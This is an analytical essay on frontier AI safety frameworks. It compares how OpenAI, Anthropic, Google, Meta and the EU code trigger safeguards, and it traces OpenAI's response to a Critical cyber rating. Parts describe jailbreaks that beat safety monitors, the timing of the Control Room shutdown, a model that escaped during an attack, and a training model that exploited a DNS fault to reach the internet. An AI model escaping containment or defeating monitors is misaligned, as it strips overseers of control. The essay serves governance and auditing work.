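| High | No | Act | No duty | Act |
| Near High | Yes | No duty | No duty | Act |
| Near High | No | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Lower | Yes | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Lower | No | No duty | No duty | No duty |

The narrowed rule no longer covers a model that is High but not autonomous, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex. The widened rule also covers an autonomous model that is near High. A joint condition widens a rule only if it uses a level below the existing trigger. "High, or High and autonomous" is the same rule as "High", because every model that is High and autonomous is already High.

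Narrowing also makes the rule more likely to miss the most dangerous model in the table, which is both High and autonomous. Suppose the cybersecurity test detects such a model 80% of the time and a rough proxy for autonomy detects it 50% of the time. If their errors are independent, the original rule applies to it 80% of the time and the narrowed rule only 40%.

The developer can reduce this problem by applying the safeguards unless it can rule out one of the abilities. If each test wrongly clears at most 5% of the models that have the ability, the narrowed rule misses at most 10% of models with both. But if no test for autonomy exists, the developer can't rule autonomy out, so every model at High needs the safeguards, as under the original rule.

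Narrowing can still make sense for an expensive safeguard that helps only against autonomous models. A developer that wants this exception should write it into the policy before it has a model that would benefit, and state which test a model must fail to qualify for the exception. The widened rule could read: "The safeguards apply if a model is High in cybersecurity, or if it is near High and we cannot rule out long-range autonomy."

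### A mixed rule for several near misses

A joint condition covers only the combinations that someone has thought to name. To catch others, a developer can count how many categories are close to their thresholds. With four categories scored from 0 to 100, it could use this mixed rule:

> Act if any category scores at least 70, or if at least three categories score at least 55.

Model B has four scores of 60, so the developer must act. Models A and C each have a score of 75 and trigger the first part of the rule, while D, with four scores of 40, still passes. The mixed rule therefore gives the same decisions on these models as the any-one rule combined with an expected-harm limit. The developer doesn't have to estimate any probabilities when testing a model, but does have to choose the 15-point margin and the number of categories.

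The drawback of that simplicity is visible in some other models. The last column is the sum of the yearly probabilities of catastrophe from the earlier example, with linear interpolation between the known values. The limit in that example was 1.5%.

| Scores | Mixed rule | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60, 60 (model B) | Act | 2.0% |
| 69, 69, 30, 30 | Pass | 1.8% |
| 54, 54, 54, 54 | Pass | 1.6% |
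| 55, 55, 55, 30 | Act | 1.4% |

The rule passes a model with two scores of 69 but stops a less risky one with three scores of 55. Adding "or if two categories score at least 65" would fix this case. The totals are also imperfect, because they leave out interactions between categories. If the two scores of 69 were for hacking and autonomy, the true risk could be well above 1.8%.

Counting several categories protects against chance errors better than lowering the threshold. Suppose a model's true score is 50 in all four categories, and test errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each category then has a 16% chance of reaching 55 by mistake. If the errors are independent, an any-one rule with a threshold of 55 would give a false alarm half the time, while a rule requiring at least three categories to reach 55 would do so only 1.4% of the time. For model B, the three-category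 rule would trigger 88% of the time. If one mistake affected every test equally, the three-category rule's false-alarm rate would rise to 16%.

The number of categories also matters. OpenAI tracks three, so requiring three near misses would be an all-together rule with a lower threshold. A model close to High in cybersecurity and self-improvement but weak in biology would not trigger it. OpenAI could instead require two near misses, which would raise the false-alarm rate in the example to 6.8%, or score long-range autonomy as a fourth category.

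### The levels a mixed rule needs

OpenAI can't apply this rule with the levels in version 2, because none is below High. Bringing back Medium would not be enough, because it covered a wide range of ability below High. A model could have three Medium ratings without being close to any threshold.

A narrower level, "near High", would need its own definition in each category. In cybersecurity, it could mean passing two of OpenAI's three evaluations. OpenAI named only one shortfall for GPT-5.2-Codex, in consistency, so that model would have been near High one release before GPT-5.3-Codex reached the threshold. In biology, near High could mean passing half of the tests for High. In self-improvement, it could mean scoring within a fixed distance of the High threshold. The developer would have to check that these definitions represent similar amounts of danger, since the rule counts them equally.

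Long-range autonomy needs the most work because it has no High threshold from which to define a near miss. A developer could measure the longest task the model can finish without help, in hours of skilled human work, and set the near level at the length of the shortest operation that could cause severe harm with human direction at only a few points. Until a developer has such a test, it should count autonomy as a near miss for any model that it lets run for hours with access to tools.

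## Deciding what a trigger sets off

The any-one rule determines when a developer has to act, but not how broad the response must be. After a single High score in cybersecurity, a developer could comply by filtering hacking requests or by stopping every training run in the company.

### Duties by category and level

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI attached separate duties to each category and level.

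| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified Critical standards; contribute to pandemic preparedness |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment (the duty in dispute since February 2026); contributions to cyberdefence | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified Critical standards |
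| Self-improvement | Security controls | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified Critical standards |

The security controls are the same in all three categories. They include strict limits on who can reach the model's weights, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. For every plausible known route to severe harm through misuse, OpenAI has to show that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will stop them before they do too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access.

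Because the requirements overlap, a new trigger can add less than expected. OpenAI has had to apply High security controls since July 2025, when it first treated a model as High in biology. The High rating in cybersecurity added safeguards against hacking. The first High rating in self-improvement, for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, added no formal requirements, because a High rating in that category requires only the security controls that the model's other ratings already required.

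The Critical duty is much heavier, but its wording leaves several points unclear. OpenAI must halt development until it has *specified* adequate standards, and a separate sentence requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. OpenAI didn't define "development" or say whether the halt covers only the model in question. The 2023 baseline exempted work that makes a model safer, but version 2 does not.

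### Narrow and broad responses

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is supposed to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks.

The main argument for a narrow safeguard is that it blocks fewer harmless requests. Suppose 3% of harmless requests to a model concern cybersecurity, and a monitor wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless requests it checks. If the developer monitors only cybersecurity, it blocks 0.15% of all harmless requests. If it monitors every subject just as strictly, it blocks 5%, or about 33 times as many. A narrow safeguard can also fit the danger better, as OpenAI argued in 2023.

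But some dangers don't stay within one category. A thief who steals a model's weights for its hacking ability also gets everything it can do in biology. Security controls therefore have to cover the whole model, whichever category triggered them.

How widely to respond therefore depends on what the safeguard has to protect.

| Danger | What needs protection | Scope of the response |
|---|---|---|
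| A user asks for help with an attack | The model's answers on one subject | One category |
| A thief copies the weights | The whole model | Every category |
| A model breaks out of a test | The research network | Every model with similar skills that runs there |
| Training rewards bad behaviour | The training method | Every model trained in the same way |

A broad response also needs stronger evidence, because triggering it by mistake costs more. In the earlier example, monitoring cost $200 million and a missed alarm cost $2 billion, so the developer should have acted at a probability of about 9%. If a complete halt cost $1 billion and prevented the same loss, the cut-off would be 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%. A developer could reasonably add targeted safeguards when it can't rule a level out, and halt when it thinks the level is fairly likely.

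### What a narrow safeguard costs users

GPT-5.3-Codex shows that even a narrow response can affect many harmless requests. A fast filter first checked whether content was about cybersecurity. If it was, a slower reasoning model judged whether the content was harmful or "high-risk dual use", meaning advanced techniques that both attackers and defenders need.

OpenAI reported two measures of the second monitor's accuracy. *Recall* is the share of dangerous items the monitor flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged items that are dangerous. The last column is calculated from the precision.

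| | Recall | Precision | False flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 1.7 |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | 3.1 |

Of every 100 responses that the monitor flagged, about 76 were low-risk. It also missed 11 of every 100 dangerous responses.

OpenAI measured these error rates on difficult examples, including borderline cases and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's rules) that had got past an earlier version of the monitor, so they don't apply to ordinary use. In everyday traffic, harmless requests are easier to recognise, but dangerous ones are also much rarer. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 responses about cybersecurity are dangerous, and the monitor catches 88.8% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 89 dangerous responses and 999 harmless ones, so only 8% of the responses it flags are dangerous.

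A flag could block the user, but OpenAI also sent some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and recorded each account's flags. People who often used high-risk functions had to verify their identity to keep their access. OpenAI said it prioritized recall and accepted that it would sometimes block low-risk use. But false flags can also reduce safety, because reviewers who have to sort through them may take longer to find a real attacker.

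The monitor could also be beaten. Testers working with earlier Codex models spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to build one that succeeded on 78% of the requests in a test set, with up to 200 tries at each. The Safety Advisory Group still found that OpenAI's safeguards, taken together, sufficiently minimised the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the lack of a required success rate in 2025. Without one, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the group's finding was wrong.

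The safeguards on GPT-6 Astra also affected work outside cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, so other agencies and businesses couldn't use them to fix their own flaws. A second monitor looks for unauthorised actions by the model and can interrupt any long task. ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the action, but if a business is using the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

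### Astra from first warning to release

Astra is the first OpenAI model to test the Critical duty. It had no part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI was already restricting its own research because of that attack. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In September, OpenAI said this pause was meant to harden its training systems after the attack, so the pause is weak evidence that the company was carrying out the Critical duty.

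The table compares OpenAI's later steps with that duty.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did | Comparison with the written duty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity; paused Astra work that missed its new security requirements | A partial pause, where the text calls for a halt if the model counts as Critical |
| 18 August | Some Astra training and tests continued, many other jobs stayed paused, and the largest training run was on hold | Still partial, while OpenAI was putting stronger requirements in place |
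| 28 August | Restarted the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra | Consistent only if Critical standards existed by then |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release; held back some smaller experimental runs | The duty clearly applied, but OpenAI announced no general halt |
| 3 September | Began the rollout | Allowed if the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk |

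The first public account, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), reported that the company would "slow down" Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework itself uses the stronger word "halt".

On 18 August, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In version 2, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the Critical rating came before the update.

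### Whether OpenAI kept its duty

The answer depends on when the duty began and when OpenAI had adequate standards for Critical.

If the duty began with the confirmed rating on 1 September, OpenAI can argue that it no longer had a reason to halt, because it had spent August writing and applying new requirements. The clause would then not have stopped any work, and OpenAI could restart the largest run four days before the rating without breaching the clause.

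If the duty began on 7 August, all development of Astra should have stopped until the standards existed, but some work continued. The standards probably didn't exist on that day. Version 2 has detailed standards only for High. On 18 August, OpenAI described stronger requirements that it had defined "over the subsequent weeks" after the Hugging Face attack and had only started to implement.

The earlier date is more convincing, because OpenAI had applied its High safeguards as soon as it could not rule out that a model had reached High. If the Critical duty began only after confirmation, OpenAI would be applying a weaker standard to the more dangerous level. On this reading, OpenAI restricted Astra substantially but did not carry out the halt.

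OpenAI can point to another passage in version 2 in its defence. That passage covers models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical, and it requires additional safeguards during development without mentioning a halt. OpenAI's actions in August fit it well. A complete halt would also have stopped useful safety work, since OpenAI confirmed the rating by running Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. A better clause would allow testing and safety work to continue under strict isolation.

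OpenAI's restrictions were tighter while it was unsure about Astra than after it was sure. That makes sense only if the safeguards improved enough in between, and OpenAI gave some evidence that they did. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

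These are OpenAI's own tests, and simulating a past failure gives limited evidence about future ones. OpenAI also said that safeguards at this level must both keep attackers from using the model for serious hacking and contain unauthorised actions by the model. It published no pass marks for either, although version 2 requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard.

Critics have focused on how OpenAI managed its models before and during the July attack. The Next Web reported that the new monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated that model. The site also said that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July. The Financial Times reported that the team was disbanded, but OpenAI says it remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

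California's lawsuit makes the broadest accusation, that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack was one of 80 known incidents, CBS News reported. If a court accepts this account, OpenAI's judgment that its safeguards were sufficient will be harder to trust, regardless of when the duty began.

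OpenAI says it tightened its standards because its models were becoming more capable, not only because of the attack. It also says the work was very costly and delayed its research.

Later that month, OpenAI responded more broadly to an incident than it had to the first Critical rating, and came closer to a real halt without a new rating. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported.

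### The framework that has not arrived

OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by early December 2026. In late September, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its November account of how it manages risk describes new processes but no new categories or thresholds. Version 2 therefore still determines how the categories combine, and any one of them can trigger duties.

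After the August announcement, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) asked whether the next framework would make the emergency safeguards permanent. OpenAI has since turned several of them into standing requirements without waiting for it, and these don't depend on a category rating:

- OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
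- Every research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved *safety case*, a structured argument about risk backed by evidence.
- A central system called Control Room checks whether each research job may keep running. It can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and it refuses all requests if it fails itself, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*.

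People are slower than Control Room. OpenAI allows 30 minutes for raising an alert. If the alert is one of the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and should pause the job if they can't. This could double the time a model has to act.

OpenAI may also add a general trigger to its policy. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman have proposed requiring companies to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would measure capability mainly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests. At the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that they can still monitor the model.

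Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures also wouldn't distinguish GPT-6.2 Sol from GPT-6.2 Astra if the two models predict text about equally well, as their similar scores on OpenAI's general index suggest they might. Adding a general limit to its risk categories would give OpenAI another trigger, but replacing the categories with that limit could let a model with one unusually dangerous ability pass.

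### When a rival releases a similar model without safeguards

Version 2 also lets OpenAI change its response because of what another company does. The clause applies if a rival releases a model that is High or Critical in a tracked category without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that category, on three conditions:

1. OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
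2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning depends on *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to existing risk. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still inconvenience its users.

The first condition is the hardest to check, because OpenAI didn't define "meaningfully". Suppose a rival's release creates a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe, and OpenAI's model would add 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards or 0.4 with weaker ones. Weakening the safeguards would raise the total from 2.1% to 2.4%, which may look small, but it would quadruple OpenAI's own contribution.

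If two companies both followed the third condition, they couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since each would have to maintain stronger ones than the other. But a careless third company could give both a reason to lower theirs.

The clause applies to one category at a time, which fits the any-one rule for misuse safeguards but not for security. If a rival gives away a powerful hacking model, OpenAI might have less reason to block hacking requests, but it would have just as much reason to protect its own model's weights, because a thief would also get the model's abilities in biology.

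The Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to this judgment, so a rival's release could lower the standard for safeguards without any announcement.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September posts on Astra. It based the release on its own safeguards being sufficient.

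### A checklist for an auditor

OpenAI has given four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to resources such as source code, monitoring systems and unreleased models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their assignments cover topics such as alignment and monitoring, but no assignment is to check whether OpenAI followed its framework. An auditor with similar access could check this in five steps.

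1. **Get the text in force.** Save a dated copy of the policy that applied when testing began, and compare it with any later version. For Astra this is version 2, which OpenAI linked to when it announced the Critical rating. Check the *Frontier Governance Framework* as well, because OpenAI wrote it to meet separate legal requirements.
2. **Date the rating.** Record when test results first suggested the level, when the company could no longer rule it out, and when it confirmed it. Ask for the report that went to the Safety Advisory Group and for the group's decision. If the policy doesn't state which date starts the duty, assess the company's conduct from each one.
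3. **Copy out the duty.** Use the exact words for that category and level, and underline the ones without a definition, such as "development" and "sufficiently minimize". Ask how the company defined them internally and when. A definition written after the rating deserves more suspicion than one written before it.
4. **Compare the duty with the action.** List every training run, evaluation and internal use of the model, with the times at which each stopped and restarted. Company announcements are too vague for this. Control Room gives each research job its own identifier and records terminations, so OpenAI should have much of this information for jobs since it introduced the system.
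5. **List the exceptions.** Find out whether the company used the rival-developer clause, counted restricted access as a safeguard, or let its leadership decide without the advisory group. For each exception, record who approved it, on what evidence, and whether the public was told. Ask separately whether the group took a rival's model into account when it found the safeguards sufficient.

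## Comparing the rule with those of other developers and regulators

An auditor applying this checklist to another company would first need to find out what counts as a trigger there. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both attach duties to a single risk, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has separate thresholds, but the company now decides whether to proceed by weighing its models' risks against their benefits. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for a judgement on each risk and another on all the risks together. The chapter is part of a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the company's public response to the code.

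| Document | Categories | Trigger | Scope of the response | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; self-improvement | Any one at High or Critical | Safeguards for that category; security for the whole model; a halt at Critical | No separate test |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Any one threshold, but a required delay also depends on rivals | Protections for that threat | Overall risk assessment, then risks against benefits |
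| Google, version 3.1 | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Any one capability level | Safeguards for that level; security for the weights | No separate test |
| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Any one threat scenario | Safeguards that bring the model down to "Moderate or lower" | One rating for the whole model |
| European Commission | The systemic risks that the developer identifies | Risk that is not acceptable | More safeguards and a new assessment | Yes, beside a judgement on each risk |
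| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber; CBRN; manipulation; loss of control | Remaining risk above acceptable levels | No deployment without further safeguards | No separate test in the public text |

### Anthropic's safety levels and Claude Opus 4

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, tied levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

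At first, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) described both models and their safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic limited the term to safeguards and matched them to capability thresholds, so that it could target its response to the capability that had crossed its threshold. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, explaining that "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic came to this view after eighteen months of using a single scale of levels. OpenAI had started from a similar assumption in 2023.

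In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level to a model for the first time, Claude Opus 4. It did so only because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology on the same kind of evidence.

The narrower protection was a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which blocked requests for help with weapons and left most other subjects alone. The broader one was stronger security for the model's weights.

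Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for this level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft. For AI research, it argued that the main danger was sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require a theft either. Matching the safeguard to the category in this way is reasonable for these two categories, but the same arguments would not apply to a category such as hacking, where a single thief could do a lot of damage. An auditor should also record the timing, because Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it.

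### Four thresholds without a fixed stop

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. It argued that overall risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

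| Threshold | What crosses it | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Significant help for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Keep the third-level protections or better ones |
| Novel weapons | Replacing one of the few hundred specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection |
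| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance on AI that has wide access to sensitive assets and moderate skill at autonomous work and subterfuge | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk |
| Automated research | Replacing all of Anthropic's research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Research into much stronger security; central logs of all critical AI development; alignment tests |

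Anthropic's misalignment threshold applies only when two conditions are both met, and one of them concerns the company's own behaviour. An unchanged model could therefore meet the threshold because Anthropic gave it more access or came to depend on it. OpenAI's thresholds have no similar condition. The condition makes sense for a danger that arises inside the company, but it means that testing the model alone can't show whether the threshold applies, and someone also has to track how staff use it.

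Doubling the pace of progress is a high bar. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in scale. At double the pace, two such years of progress happen in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress steady while other sources of progress run out. AI could therefore do a large share of the research without meeting the threshold, as long as it couldn't replace the entire staff.

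Crossing a threshold no longer leads automatically to a pause. Anthropic now publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. In it, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after safeguards for each threat and discusses whether it has crossed the threshold. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

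Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both of which involve a model that has reached the automated-research threshold or is about to:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its close rivals have strong safety measures.** It must delay as needed until its own are at least as good.

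Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is the case Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that is a statement of intent. Meeting three of its four thresholds therefore can't oblige it to delay anything, and meeting the fourth can do so only if a condition about other companies also holds.

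### What an overall argument adds and what it gives up

An overall assessment could catch a model like B, or one whose abilities are more dangerous together, even if nobody has written a condition for it in advance. Anthropic has also promised to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk because of rivals' models. A company that reports only whether a model crossed each threshold doesn't have to disclose this.

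Anthropic also gives a practical reason. It found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for future models, and preferred to state what a developer must be able to argue and which attackers the argument must cover. OpenAI had the opposite problem with Astra, because it had not yet written its standards for Critical.

The drawback is that no result obliges Anthropic to stop. Unlike the expected-harm rule, its policy sets no limit on total risk, so the company could approve B and reject A, or the reverse, depending on how it weighed the benefits. Counting benefits also allows the offsetting that the any-one rule prevents, because a useful product can make up for a high score in any category.

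Anthropic has committed to having outsiders review about once a year whether it followed its main procedures, but they don't examine whether its decisions were right. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report's substance only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times.

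The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and complained that the change broke promises many people had relied on. The complaint is fair about the pause. Anthropic could have added the overall assessment to its old triggers, which would have covered models like B while keeping the duty to stop for models like A. Its argument about rivals is a reason to attach conditions to a pause, but has little bearing on whether one dangerous ability should be enough to start discussing one.

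### Google's capability levels

Google builds its framework around *critical capability levels*. Each is the minimum set of abilities that would let a model without safeguards cause severe harm. Google has one for CBRN weapons, one for cyberattacks, one for manipulation and two for AI research. In April 2026 it added *tracked capability levels*, which mark significant but not severe dangers. So far there are two, one for CBRN weapons and one for a model's ability to get around basic oversight. OpenAI had done the opposite a year earlier by removing its lower levels.

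Under Google's framework, reaching one level is enough to trigger duties, but the safeguards need only make the risk acceptable "relative just to the specific T/CCL", meaning the tracked or critical level in question. A model that reaches no level counts as acceptable for further development and deployment, so Model B would pass. Google also sets *alert thresholds* slightly below its critical levels and looks more closely at a model that reaches one. These would help with Model B only one category at a time, because several alerts together have no more effect than each would alone.

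To reach any of the three misuse levels, a model must cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. This shared standard is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended, and it should make the levels easier to compare across categories than OpenAI's are. But Google gives no figure for severe harm, so nobody outside the company can make the comparison.

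Google kept a threshold for manipulation, which OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory, but it carries the same duties as the one for cyberattacks. A model that reached only the manipulation threshold would therefore need an approved safety case before release.

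Google recommends a security level for each capability level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. The recommended security level is "2+" for the three misuse capability levels, 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and 4 for one that can fully replace a research team. A model that reached several capability levels would need the highest security level recommended for any of them.

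The exceptions are broad. Google can accept weaker security if it matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It can also count rivals' poorly protected models as a reason its own adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI's clause on rivals, Google's framework doesn't require a public announcement when this happens. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomed the tracked levels and the higher security standard, but found that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

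### Meta's threat scenarios

Meta applies the any-one rule to *threat scenarios*, which are smaller units than categories. It starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as a cyberattack with large-scale casualties, and describes scenarios that could lead to each. Meta rates a model High if its deployment could substantially contribute to "any threat scenario". It rates a model Critical if continued development could do so, or if deployment would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced this version in April and described it as more rigorous.

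The framework lists three scenarios for cybersecurity, five for chemical and biological weapons and four for loss of control. Twelve scenarios create more chances of a false alarm than three categories would, although the effect is limited because several scenarios depend on the same abilities. Scenarios have the advantage that each can combine abilities from different fields. In one, an AI system disables its monitors, which requires both awareness of the monitoring and the skill to interfere with it. OpenAI needed a disputed clause to connect these two abilities.

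The choice of scenarios also affects what counts as a cyber risk. Meta includes large-scale fraud, in which a model finds victims, builds relationships with them and launders the money. Meta could therefore rate a model High for its ability to commit fraud, even if the model couldn't break into computer systems.

Meta is less clear about how it decides the overall rating. It says that its thresholds express a model's "overall risk" and that it sets the rating through "aggregation of assessments" across scenarios. Averaging the assessments would contradict the rule that any one scenario is enough, so aggregation is consistent with that rule only if a single serious result decides the rating. Meta should say so, because the people who assign the rating could otherwise defend either method.

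The Critical row has a further weakness. At High, Meta requires access controls and security to prevent theft of the weights, with no exception for cost. At Critical, where the model is more dangerous, it requires heightened controls only as far as they are technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

### Each risk or the overall risk: the EU code

Independent experts drafted the code's safety chapter for the Commission. They expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, those with the most advanced models. A developer that signs must complete four steps before it puts a model on the EU market:

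1. Identify the systemic risks that the model creates.
2. Analyse each of them.
3. Determine whether they are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the second step is "analysing each identified systemic risk", which means one at a time. The third is "determining whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", which could mean that each risk must be acceptable on its own or that the risks must be acceptable together. Measure 4.1, which governs this decision, requires both each identified systemic risk and the overall systemic risk to be acceptable. The result decides whether the developer may go ahead with development, sale and use.

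This has the same structure as the two tests suggested for models A and B, but the code doesn't set a limit for either test. Each developer writes and justifies its own acceptance criteria, so two developers could both follow the code and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

The European Commission also requires developers to estimate, for each risk with defined tiers, when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. None of the company policies offers such estimates. A developer that expected its risk categories to rise together would have to give similar dates for all of them. After a few years, regulators could compare those forecasts with what happened.

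### OpenAI's answer to the code

OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the safety framework that the code requires. Before accepting the remaining risk, OpenAI reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and adds safety margins. This meets the requirement to judge each risk, except for manipulation, which has no tiers. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits that risk better than testing before release.

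The document has much less on overall risk. OpenAI promises to record why "the systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable. The plural comes from the code and could describe four separate judgements. OpenAI also promises to record foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, but it does not explain how it would decide about a model like B. The document also does not list the safeguards for each tier or forecast when OpenAI will reach the next one, although the code calls for both. It is only a summary, so the full version may include them.

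In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises a halt at Critical. The Frontier Governance Framework, which was written for regulators, does not mention this promise. Under it, even a model in the top tier may go ahead if OpenAI judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

### One model over the threshold in cybersecurity

Suppose a developer trains a model that can carry out complete cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended companies, cheaply and with no human involved, but is far below the threshold in every other risk category. Suppose also that it meets Google's standard of severe harm, which doesn't follow from this description alone.

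| Document | Before public release | Inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High: safeguards against misuse for hacking | Security controls; misalignment safeguards for large-scale use, subject to the dispute over autonomy |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Tier 2: acceptable remaining risk and a written justification | Covers only some internal uses, where a model might evade oversight |
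| Google | A safety case, approval, and security at level 2+ or judged adequate | The same security |
| Meta | High: validated safeguards that reduce the risk to Moderate or lower | Access controls and protection for the weights |
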